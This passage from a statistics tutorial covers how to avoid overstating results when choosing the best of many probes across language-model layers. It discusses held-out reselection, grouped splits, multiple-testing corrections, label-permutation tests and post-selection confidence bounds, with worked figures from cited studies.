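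A fourth paper, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), found larger relative differences for a weaker signal. It chose the layer with the highest average partial correlation on validation data and evaluated that layer again on a test split. The two scores differed by 4.3% on average across 12 models, and by 14.1% for one model with a validation score of 0.275. Nine of the 12 models scored lower on the test split. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more would score lower about 7% of the time. Selection may explain only part of the gap, because the validation scores were averaged over seven random seeds and the test scores over only three.

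### Related examples in different folds

Held-out reselection works only if the test examples are new in the way that matters for the claim. If a dataset contains several examples of the same word, question or person, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. A probe can then score well by recognising the word, question or person.

An early version of the experiment in *Character Information in Language Models* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers probed for the most frequent letter in a word, using about 100 words. Under random splits, the probe scored 100% at its best layer because it had memorised the words. When they kept all examples of a word in the same fold, accuracy was 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% from always guessing the most common letter.

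That second result was too low because each fold left only about 26 words for training. With a pool of 6,000 words and the same grouping, accuracy rose to 84.5%, against a baseline of 25.6%. The paper notes that the experiments also differed in the number of examples and the layers tested, so the larger pool may not explain the whole increase.

Nested cross-validation does not help if it splits the data by the wrong unit, because the inner and outer folds then contain the same leak. Repeating it makes the estimate more stable but does not remove the error. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, that dataset has only 30 independent units.

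This limits what Lee and colleagues' comparison can show. Their 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, must include several answers to the same question, because the benchmark has only 817 questions. If related answers fall into different folds, ordinary and nested cross-validation can give similar scores that are both too high. Cho and colleagues kept each question in a single outer fold. They did not group the inner folds by question, but this affects only which setting is selected and does not bias the outer score.

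### Layers chosen on one kind of data

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show whether the selected probe will work on data from other sources. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. They trained five types of probe on every fifth layer of seven models, using nine collections of texts in seven languages. They measured agreement with the true levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

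They first mixed the collections and tested on a held-out 20% of the texts, where the 345 probes averaged 0.587. They then trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, rotating through all nine. The resulting 2,295 probes averaged 0.379. The probes' average lead over a baseline that used only text, sentence and word length was 0.141 on the mixed data and 0.043 on collections left out of training.

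The mix of proficiency levels differs between collections. In one Italian collection, 775 of the 806 texts are at A2 or B1, while in one English collection 373 of 488 are at B2 or above. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well by detecting the language or the essay topic, without measuring proficiency. A random split does not prevent this, even if researchers choose the layer on separate data.

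The best layer also changed. A neural-network probe on the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.740 at its best layer in the mixed data and 0.473 at its best layer in the new collections. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan picked the second layer after seeing its scores, so the layer chosen on the mixed data would have scored at most 0.473 in the new collections.

A probe chosen on one kind of data can still work on another. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They chose the layer and regularisation strength on held-out data constructed the same way. The selected probes then distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three English benchmarks better than the model's own sentence probabilities did. Because the researchers did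 not use the benchmarks to choose the probes, the benchmark scores are a fair test of them, although another layer might have done better.

### Repeated use of the test set

A test set also loses its independence, and becomes a validation set, when researchers look at the result, change the probe suite and test again. Suppose the researchers in the running example try ten unrelated suites, each time choosing a probe on other data and scoring it on the same 1,000 test examples. If every chosen probe has a true accuracy of 50%, the best of the ten test scores averages 52.4%. The inflation can be much larger if they use earlier scores to design later probes.

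Rubin and colleagues disclose that they chose the main setting of their experiment after examining a wider sweep of layers and disturbance strengths. In that setting, the probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time early in the model's training, compared with 11.1% by chance. That gap is far too large for the choice of setting to explain, but the same choice would be a serious concern for a result a few points above chance.

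The safest remedy is to use a fresh test set for each round. When data are scarce, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Researchers may use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each probe, the algorithm compares the average scores on the training set and the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

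Both rules limit how much researchers can learn about the particular examples in the holdout, and so how closely they can fit later probes to those examples. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted probes grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitted probes as the method's main restriction and proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no.

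Dwork and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why such short answers help. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so they can lead researchers to at most 1,024 different final analyses. If each of these analyses, fixed in advance, would mislead with probability at most β, the one the researchers actually reach misleads with probability at most 1,024β. An exact score reveals more than a yes or no, so each look at one can lead to many more possible analyses.

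## Significance tests that account for the whole search

Held-out reselection gives an unbiased score for the winning probe, but it leaves fewer examples for each step. Researchers who only want to know whether any probe beats chance can instead score every probe on all the test examples and raise the score required for significance.

### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests a study makes. For a single test at the 5% level, this rate is at most 5%. For 640 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the same level, it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴⁰, which is practically 100%.

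The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α by testing each of k hypotheses at level α/k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most k × α/k = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, tests each of its comparisons at level 0.01/120 to keep the family-wise error rate below 1%.

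In the running example, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/640, or about 0.00008. A probe must score 3.78 standard deviations above chance instead of 1.645, which raises the passing score from 52.6% to 50 + 3.78 × 1.58 = 56.0%. Multiplying each p-value by 640 and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same decisions. A score of 54.9%, the expected best among 640 independent uninformative probes, has a p-value of about 0.001 before this correction and 0.6 after it.

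The higher threshold makes weak signals harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of passing, a probe needs a true accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 53.9% for a single planned test. The correction can still detect a weak signal more often than splitting the data does. If one of 640 independent probes has a true accuracy of 57% and the rest are at chance, that probe passes the Bonferroni threshold on 1,000 examples about 74% of the time. If the researchers instead choose a probe on 500 examples and test it on the other 500, they select that probe and find it significant only about 47% of the time.

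Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. Researchers sort the p-values, compare the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1) and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose that k₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Before its first wrong rejection, the method can have rejected only the k − k₀ false hypotheses, so the threshold at that point is at most α/k₀. A wrong rejection therefore requires at least one of the k₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value of α/k₀ or less, and the probability of that is at most α.

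Holm's method gains little over Bonferroni when there are many tests. Even after 320 of the 640 probes have passed, it lowers the passing score only to 55.7%.

Both corrections depend on counting every comparison that the researchers might have reported. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) applied Holm's method to 18 differences between groups of proteins, and nine remained significant. They fixed the set of 18 before seeing the results, because narrowing it afterwards to the differences that stood out would itself be a form of selection.

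### Readable anywhere, or readable at particular layers

For a presence claim, the null hypothesis is that all 640 probes are at chance, and a single score above the corrected threshold is enough to reject it. Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni here, since both compare the smallest p-value with α/k.

To claim that the concept is readable at particular layers, researchers need to test each of the 32 layers separately. Each layer's p-value must account for choosing the best of its 20 probes. The researchers then correct the 32 p-values for the number of layers. Holm's method is appropriate if they plan to draw conclusions about individual layers, because it limits the probability that even one of the layers listed as significant is a false positive.

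If a few errors would do little harm, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results they report. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/k, and reports the i smallest. If 16 of the 32 layers have p-values of 0.025 or less, the method reports all 16 at the 5% level, because 16 × 0.05/32 = 0.025. Holm's method would report none of them unless the smallest p-value was at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

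The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied the method to 330 comparisons of how language models respond to pressure, and 124 remained significant at the 5% level. One could expect about six false positives in a list of that length, but the method does not identify which ones.

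When the concept is not readable at any layer, every reported layer is an error, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. If the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports any layers, the result is therefore valid evidence that the concept is readable somewhere, although the evidence for each individual layer is weaker.

### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when probes make similar predictions. At the pairwise correlation of 0.8 considered earlier, a threshold of 54.6% is enough for the 640 probes, but Bonferroni still requires 56.0%. A selection-aware permutation test estimates the appropriate threshold from the data, so researchers do not need to calculate an effective number of tests:

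1. Run the whole search with the real labels and record the best score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the representations unchanged.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including the choice of the winner, and record the new best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B best scores from shuffled labels.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled best scores that are at least T)/(B + 1).

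When the test records the maximum score, it is the maxT procedure that Westfall and Young described in 1993. Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries of a search, such as the average of the top few scores.

The test is valid because, if the labels are unrelated to the representations, the real labels are as likely as any shuffled version. The same search processes all of them, so T is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 best scores. With B = 199, p is at most 0.05 only when T is among the ten highest scores, which has probability 10/200. Ties can only make the test more conservative. This argument holds however complicated the search is.

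The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without it, ten shuffles would give p = 0 whenever T was the highest score, even though T would be the highest by chance one time in 11.

The labels researchers shuffle determine which steps they must rerun. In the running example, they train the probes on separate data, so the 1,000 test labels affect only the scoring and the choice of the best probe. They can save each probe's predictions, shuffle the test labels, and recalculate the 640 accuracies and their maximum without retraining the probes.

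With cross-validation, the same labels also train the probes, so each shuffle requires refitting them. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested whether probes can detect that a model saw a benchmark during training. In simulations without this effect, shuffling the labels and refitting the probes gave false positives 2.0% to 2.5% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Resampling the examples while keeping the fitted probes fixed gave 3.0% to 8.7%, because this method ignored the variability of the fit.

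Even the division into folds can use the labels, because researchers often stratify folds so that each has the same mix of classes. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) initially kept the folds built from the real labels while shuffling, and the average AUROC under shuffled labels was 0.471, below chance. Rebuilding the folds for each shuffle raised the average to 0.499.

Researchers can also use the distribution of maxima to identify layers. If 5% of the shuffled searches have a best score above 54.6%, researchers can declare every probe that scores above 54.6% significant, not only the best one. This controls the family-wise error rate as long as the scores of the uninformative probes are distributed the same way whether or not other probes are informative.

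A maximum is easiest to use when all the scores are similarly noisy. If some layers have noisier scores, they produce most of the shuffled maxima and raise the threshold for every other layer. Standardising the scores can help, but it can also introduce problems. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for internal features that were more active in one group of texts than in another. Standardised differences were larger under random labels than under the real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the standard deviations. The paper used raw differences instead, and the largest was 31.55, compared with an average maximum of 1.43 over 200 shuffles.

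### Freezing the winner before shuffling

Choosing the winner with the real labels and then refitting only that probe under each shuffle compares the best of many scores with the scores of a single probe. With 640 independent uninformative probes, this test would almost always give a false positive, because the winner averages 54.9% and the significance threshold for a single probe is only 52.6%.

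Alve measured this effect in simulated studies of 40 participants whose data had no relation to the outcome. With eight candidate classifiers, freezing the winner gave false positives in 24% of the studies, while rerunning the search under every shuffle gave 4%. With four candidates, the rates were 10% and 3.3%. With one candidate, both methods gave 6.7% because there was nothing to select. With eight candidates, the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs was 0.667 with a frozen winner and 0.719 with a full search, so freezing the winner set the threshold about 0.05 too low.

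Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The 24% rate is six false positives in 25 studies, and the 4% rate is one in 25. An exact 95% interval for the 24% rate is about 9% to 45%. The simulation supports the theoretical argument for rerunning the search, but it only roughly estimates the harm from the shortcut.

For a strong signal, the shortcut may make no difference. Alve also predicted depression from the wrist movements of 55 people, with an AUROC of 0.928. None of the 23 matched shuffles reached that score with either method, so both gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/24, or about 0.042.

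### The best of 29 layers, and the best of 1,024 heads

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied the full test to a search over layers. Vicidomini ran 45 pairs of statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", through the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each of 29 layers, Vicidomini took the main direction along which the two statements in a pair differed and measured how well it separated true from false statements in held-out pairs. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.938.

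Vicidomini built the null distribution by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within each pair, repeating the scan of all 29 layers and recording the highest AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, these maxima averaged 0.588, and their 95th percentile was 0.664. Choosing the best layer therefore raised the AUROC almost 0.09 above chance on average, but no repetition came close to the observed 0.938. The p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

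The threshold depends heavily on the amount of data. On 250 pairs from two harder datasets, the best AUROC was only 0.638, but again none of the 200 repetitions reached it. On the original 45 pairs, a score of 0.638 would not have been significant at the 5% level.

A significant result does not correct the size of the winning score. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B for those whose internal distances between demographic groups matched the differences in the groups' survey answers. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile of the best correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group.

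The real maximum was significant for all six types. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0155), but two kinds of held-out selection gave estimates of only 0.21 to 0.32. The permutation test supports the claim that some head carries a signal, but the held-out estimates better indicate its strength.

### One shuffle for all layers

Each shuffle must assign the same labels to every layer. The real search uses one set of labels throughout, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to be right or wrong by chance on the same examples. Shuffling separately at each layer destroys this correlation. If the scores of the 640 probes in the running example had a correlation of 0.8, giving each probe its own shuffle would make the scores independent and raise the threshold from 54.6% to about 56.0%. The test would still control false positives, but it would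 miss more real signals.

For other summaries of a search, separate shuffles can make the test too lenient. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues studied rules for deciding at which layer a concept first becomes readable. A common rule picks the first layer where a probe exceeds its threshold and keeps doing so for several layers in a row. Correlated layers often exceed their thresholds together by chance, so this rule is less cautious than it seems.

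One study probed all 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, to find which parts of a protein form a pocket that binds other molecules. It shuffled the labels 100 times, applied each shuffle at every layer, and set a 5% threshold for each layer. To measure how often each rule found a signal in the shuffled data, it compared each shuffled curve with thresholds calculated from the other 99.

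| Layers in a row above the threshold | False positives in shuffled data | Expected for 48 independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% to 71% | 91% |
| 3 | 12% to 17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4% to 7% | Less than 0.01% |

The ranges in the middle column cover four groups of proteins, and the last column is calculated from the 5% threshold. Correlation between layers makes it less likely that at least one layer passes by chance but much more likely that three neighbouring layers pass together. Researchers who used independent shuffles to check the three-layer rule would conclude that it almost never fails.

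In a simulation with strongly correlated layers, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. The three-layer rule placed its start at stage 1, while the five-layer rule placed it correctly. They adopted the five-layer rule before probing the real model. The choice of rule did not affect their main result, because the pocket labels were readable above the threshold at every layer.

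### Shuffling related examples in blocks

Labels are exchangeable only if any rearrangement would have been equally likely under the null hypothesis. Ordinary shuffling breaks this condition when examples are related, so the shuffles must preserve the grouping. The right method depends on whether the label varies within a group:

- **Every example in a group has the same label.** Researchers should move labels between whole groups. If a dataset has many recordings of each patient and the label is a diagnosis, all of one patient's recordings must receive the same shuffled label.
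- **Labels vary within a group.** Researchers should usually shuffle within each group. Vicidomini swapped the labels within pairs of statements, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled them within each protein, which kept the share of positive labels in every protein the same.

Ignoring the groups can cause more false positives than ignoring selection. In Alve's main simulation, each participant contributed 8 to 30 similar recordings. A test that treated the recordings as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of studies with no effect. Shuffling the labels by participant reduced this to between 2.5% and 10%.

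Block shuffling allows fewer labellings, so with few groups the smallest possible p-value may be too large to be useful. Eight pairs, for example, allow only 2⁸ = 256 sets of swaps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) runs its permutation test only when the selection data and the evaluation data each contain at least eight distinct pairs. Otherwise it records the result as untestable.

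### A published conclusion that changed

Gröger and colleagues used a permutation test to re-examine evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow. Earlier work had compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and reported the highest similarity, which was greater for more capable language models.

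They repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 images and their captions. For each shuffle, they randomly reassigned the captions to the images, applied the same reassignment to all layers and recorded the highest similarity. Their calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), where T is the highest similarity in the unshuffled data and τ is the threshold from the shuffled maxima. The score is zero if T is below τ. The formula applies to measures for which perfect similarity is 1.

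One such measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the examples in two representations. Its correlation with the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that checks only whether the same examples are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports growing agreement about which examples are neighbours, but offers little support for convergence of the overall arrangement.

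The calibration corrects for both the choice of the best pair of layers and the width of the representations (the number of coordinates in each vector). CKA tends to be above zero even for unrelated representations, and it rises with width when the number of examples is fixed. Larger models usually have both wider representations and more layers, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 cannot be attributed to selection alone.

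In the same paper, Gröger and colleagues isolated the effect of selection by simulating unrelated random representations of fixed width and varying the number of layers from 2 to 128. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. The maximum still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking it, but it stayed flat when they calibrated the maximum itself.

Width probably explains most of the change in the real data. The neighbour measure also used the maximum over all pairs of layers, but width hardly affects it. With ten neighbours and 1,024 examples, its expected value for unrelated representations is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width. Calibration barely changed this measure's trend, so searching over layers does not seem to have created it. This evidence is indirect, because selection may inflate CKA by a different amount.

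### Computing cost and the number of shuffles

If every shuffle requires new fits, 999 shuffles of the running example take 640,000 fits, including those for the real search. Nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds raises the total to about 16 million. However, researchers need to extract the activations from the language model only once, and they can run the shuffles in parallel.

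Braun avoids most of this work by using ridge regression, a regularised linear probe fitted with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Its predictions are the vector of labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the representations and the folds. Each layer's matrix therefore needs calculating only once, and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. Braun estimates that this stage takes seconds on a laptop for 24 layers, 1,000 examples in each class and 1,000 shuffles. The method does not work for logistic regression, whose predictions are not linear in the labels. It also requires either a regularisation strength that does not depend on the labels or a separate matrix for each strength in the search.

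With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so using too few can make significance impossible. Jalal-Kamali probed every fourth layer of an 80-layer model for whether the model was about to ask a clarifying question, and compared each layer with a separate set of 200 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers requires 0.0025, so no layer could have passed it, however strong its signal. The best balanced accuracy was 0.866 on 100 examples, which is too far above chance (0.5) to be explained by picking the best of 20 layers. The correction matters more for the early layers, where the signal was weaker.

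Recording the maximum over all the layers solves this problem by producing one p-value for the whole search. Researchers who need several separate tests can plan enough comparisons to reach the smaller p-values that a correction for multiple testing requires. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the effect of removing a direction from a model's activations with that of removing each of 500 random directions. This allows p-values as small as 0.002, which is low enough for Holm's method with the paper's eight main tests.

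### Exchangeability and earlier choices

A permutation test does not distinguish the intended concept from a feature that accompanies it, such as sentence length, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both. Braun refused to give a verdict when the benchmark and comparison texts came from different periods, because the two sets of texts differed in ways unrelated to whether the model had seen them.

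The null distribution can also be too narrow when researchers estimate a quantity before shuffling and then hold it fixed. Braun did this with a baseline, estimated from a random split of the comparison texts, that was subtracted to adjust for ordinary differences between texts. When Braun repeated the split with different random seeds, the baseline varied more than the shuffled scores did. Including this variation raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

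The test accounts only for the search that researchers repeat on shuffled labels. Suppose they try several datasets, definitions of the concept or ways of combining tokens, then choose a search of 640 probes based on what worked. Repeating those 640 fits on shuffled labels does not reproduce the earlier exploration, so the p-value is too small. Alve recommends fixing the full analysis before the final test, and notes that only preregistration or a new set of participants can deal with choices made after seeing earlier results.

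## Confidence bounds for the winning probe

A significance test can establish that some probe beats chance without showing by how much. A lower confidence bound for the winner's true accuracy shows both. The winner's true accuracy cannot exceed that of the strongest probe in the suite, so a valid lower bound for the winner is also valid for the strongest probe.

### Why the ordinary bound fails

Suppose the winner in the running example scores 56.5% on the 1,000 test examples. The standard error of this score is √(0.565 × 0.435/1,000), or 1.57 percentage points, so the ordinary 95% lower bound is 56.5 − 1.645 × 1.57 = 53.9%. For a probe chosen in advance, this bound exceeds the probe's true accuracy only when luck has raised the score by more than 1.645 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time. Choosing the highest score favours probes that had this luck.

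If k independent probes are equally accurate, the winner is the one with the largest error (estimated minus true accuracy). Its 95% lower bound is correct only if all k errors stay below 1.645 standard errors, which has probability 0.95ᵏ. That is 90% for two probes, 60% for ten and practically zero for 640. Coverage stays close to 95% only when one probe is so much better than the rest that it almost always wins.

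### Bounds that hold for every probe at once

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, studied the same problem in linear regression, where researchers try many subsets of the predictors and report the coefficients from the subset they prefer. Their solution carries over to probes. Let tⱼ = (âⱼ − aⱼ)/σⱼ be the error of probe j in standard errors, and choose K so that

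P(maxⱼ tⱼ ≤ K) ≥ 0.95.

Whichever probe w the researchers pick, t_w cannot exceed the largest tⱼ, so t_w ≤ K also holds with at least 95% probability. Rearranging gives

a_w ≥ â_w − Kσ_w.

This bound is simultaneous, so it holds however the researchers picked w. They may take the highest score, prefer a layer whose neighbours also did well, or change their minds after looking at a plot. They only need to fix the list of candidates without using the test labels. Berk and colleagues consider this freedom important because, in much applied work, researchers probably look at the data more than they report.

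K has to be large enough for the bound to hold under the worst possible way of choosing a probe, and a larger K lowers the bound. With the Bonferroni correction, K is 3.78 for 640 probes, and the winner's lower bound falls from 53.9% to 50.6%. If the probes had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, a K of about 2.9 would be enough and the bound would be about 52%.

### Rink and Brannath's bootstrap method

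Researchers rarely know how strongly their probes' errors are correlated. Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, account for the correlation by resampling the test examples. Their method needs only the true labels and each model's predictions, so it requires no retraining:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the test examples, with replacement, and score every model on it. Repeat this B times.
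2. Replace each model's score in each resample with its percentile among that model's own B scores. This puts models with different accuracies and standard errors on one scale.
3. Record the highest percentile that any model reaches in each resample, and find the 95th percentile of these maxima. Call it u.
4. Give the test examples unequal weights that lower the winner's accuracy, which means giving less weight to examples it classified correctly. Adjust the weights until a share u of resamples drawn with them would score no higher than the winner's observed score.
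5. Report the winner's accuracy under these weights as the lower bound.

Steps 4 and 5 are bootstrap tilting, a standard technique. They find the true accuracy at which the observed score would be just surprising enough to reject it. For a single model, u is 0.95. Step 3 raises u to allow for the search, in the same way as the maxT permutation test. Every model is scored on the same resamples. If the models make similar predictions, they reach high percentiles on the same resamples, so u rises only a little.

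Step 4 can reuse the same resamples for every set of weights. If example i has weight pᵢ, each resample counts in proportion to the product of n·pᵢ over the examples it contains. The method fails if the winner classifies every test example correctly, because no weighting can then lower its accuracy. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound for that case.

They tested the method on lasso models, which are regularised linear classifiers that set many weights to zero. For each simulated dataset, they trained 100 models with different regularisation strengths. They used validation data to keep either the single best model, the top 10% or, with cross-validation, all those within one standard error of the best. From the models they kept, they chose the one with the highest test score and calculated its bound. The test sets had 50 or 100 examples for accuracy and 100 or 150 for AUROC, and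 they used another 20,000 examples to measure true performance. Some datasets had 1,000 independent features, ten of them informative, and the rest had correlated features, nonlinear effects and some wrong labels.

In 5,000 runs of each configuration, the adjusted bounds' coverage exceeded the intended 95% in most cases and varied less than that of the standard methods. The bounds were slightly conservative for accuracy. DeLong's interval, a common choice for AUROC, fell short of the intended coverage even when applied to a single preselected model. Evaluating several models led to slightly better final choices than evaluating one, but this advantage shrank as the samples grew.

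When the candidates are similar, the adjustment may lower the confidence bound only slightly. On a breast cancer dataset with 175 test cases, six preselected models all scored 96.0%. The adjusted lower bound was 92.8%, compared with 92.9% from ordinary tilting for one preselected model. Tilting with a correction that treats the six models as independent gave 91.3%.

Probes from different layers and of different types probably agree less than lasso models that differ only in regularisation. A large suite of probes needs more than the 10,000 resamples that Rink and Brannath used for accuracy. With 640 independent probes, at least one probe would reach its own highest score in about 6% of those resamples. The 95th percentile of the maxima would then be 1, and step 4 would have no useful solution. Researchers can draw more resamples or first use validation data to narrow the list of candidates,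 as Rink and Brannath did.

### Conditioning on the win

Conditional selective inference corrects only for the selection that actually took place. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, summarize the aim as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They imagine scientists who measure effects with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates above 1 or below −1. When the true effect is zero, the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a false positive in 16% of these tests. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 lowers the rate to 5%.

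For a winning probe, the relevant fact is that it beat the runner-up. Assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a known standard error σ, and let r be the runner-up's score. Probe w wins exactly when â_w > r. Because â_w is independent of the other scores, they reveal nothing about it beyond this inequality. Given the win, â_w therefore has a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything below r removed and the remainder scaled up to a total probability of 1. For any x above r,

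P(â_w ≥ x | w won, r) = [1 − Φ((x − a_w)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − a_w)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The conditional lower bound is the value of a_w that makes this probability 5% when x is the observed score. If the true accuracy were any lower, such a high score would be rarer than that, even among the searches this probe wins. The true accuracies of the other 639 probes do not appear in the formula.

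If the runner-up scored 52%, the bound is 53.8%. With a true accuracy of 53.8%, the winner's score is 1.71 standard errors above that accuracy and the runner-up's is 1.16 below it, so the ratio is 0.044/0.878 = 0.05. The winner would beat 52% most of the time at that accuracy, so the correction lowers the ordinary bound by only 0.1 points.

If the runner-up scored 56%, the bound drops to about 42%, although the winner's own score has not changed.

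### Why close races give such low bounds

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) explains the formula as a ratio of two p-values. The numerator is the winner's ordinary p-value for a hypothesised accuracy, and the denominator is the runner-up's p-value for the same accuracy. A 95% bound is therefore the accuracy at which a score as high as the winner's would be 20 times rarer than one as high as the runner-up's.

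When the two scores are half a point apart, they are almost equally surprising at any plausible accuracy. A normal distribution falls steeply enough to make one 20 times rarer than the other only far out in its tail. For a small gap g between the scores, the distance from the winner's score down to the bound is roughly

σ² ln(20)/g ≈ 3σ²/g.

With σ = 1.57 and g = 0.5, this is almost 15 points. Halving the gap doubles the distance.

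Conditioning on the win discards the information that the probe scored above 56%. The only evidence left is how far above 56% it scored, and half a point barely helps distinguish a true accuracy of 45% from one of 55%. The test for a presence claim loses information in the same way. Against chance, the winner's p-value is about 0.00002 and the runner-up's is about 0.00007, so the conditional p-value is 0.27. The conditional test fails here because a second probe also scored high, even though that should make the concept's presence more credible.

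The 42% figure also depends on the normal approximation more than nine standard errors into the tail. Exact binomial probabilities give 41.5% if a tie with the runner-up counts as a win and 38% if it does not. Fithian and colleagues warn that conditioning can make an otherwise adequate approximation unreliable.

When many probes are about equally good, the winner's lead is usually small. Among 640 independent probes with equal true accuracy near 50%, the winner beats the runner-up by about half a percentage point on average. The conditional bound is higher than the Bonferroni bound only if the lead exceeds about 1.3 points, which happens in about 6% of such searches. Conditioning works much better when one probe stands out. If the winner scored 60% and the runner-up 55%, the conditional bound would be 57.4% and the Bonferroni bound 54.1%.

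### Correlated scores and other selection rules

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, derived the truncated normal distribution for a much wider class of selection rules. Their result covers normally distributed data and any selection rule that linear inequalities can describe. Selecting the winner from 640 probes is one such rule, described by 639 inequalities of the form â_w ≥ âⱼ.

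The derivation splits the data into the quantity of interest and a remainder that is independent of it. Given the remainder, each inequality becomes an upper or lower limit on the quantity of interest. The tightest limits are the truncation points of the normal distribution.

For probes with equal standard errors and a common correlation ρ, the remainder for probe j is âⱼ − ρâ_w. Substituting this into the inequalities shows that the winner's score must exceed

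â_w − (â_w − r)/(1 − ρ),

where â_w and r stand for the two observed scores. Correlation therefore makes the lead count for more. Probes that agree on most examples share most of their luck, so a half-point lead is harder to get by chance. With ρ = 0.8, a runner-up at 56% has the same effect as an independent one at 54%, and the bound rises from 42% to 53.0%.

This gain depends on knowing the correlation accurately. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the bound would be 50.4%. When correlations differ between pairs of probes, the probe that sets the limit may not be the runner-up.

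Lee, Sun and colleagues also compared methods on a diabetes dataset in which the lasso had selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were about as long as ordinary ones. Simultaneous intervals were 1.36 times as long as ordinary ones, and intervals from half the data were about 1.41 times as long. The fourth variable was significant by the ordinary interval but not under any of the three corrections.

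### Hybrid bounds

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners*, combine the simultaneous and conditional approaches to limit how far the bound can fall when the top probes score almost equally. They reserve a small part, β, of the permitted error for a simultaneous bound, then calculate a conditional bound assuming the simultaneous one is correct.

Sood writes the resulting test in terms of p-values. For independent probes, let p₁ be the winner's p-value and p₂ the runner-up's, both calculated for the same hypothesised accuracy. The hybrid test rejects that accuracy when

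p₁ ≤ c·p₂ + (1 − c)·β_k,

where c = (α − β)/(1 − β) and β_k = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/k). The lower bound is the point below which the test rejects every accuracy. Setting β = 0 gives the conditional method, and setting β = α gives the simultaneous one.

The proof first shows that the winner's p-value at its true accuracy exceeds β_k with probability at least 1 − β. When it does, the p-value must lie between β_k and p₂, and the rule rejects only if it falls in the lowest fraction c of that range. The total error is therefore at most β + (1 − β)c = α.

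The table shows the result of each method for a winning probe with 56.5% accuracy, selected from 640 independent probes with 1,000 test examples. The hybrid bound uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.005.

| 95% lower bound | Runner-up at 52% | Runner-up at 55% | Runner-up at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
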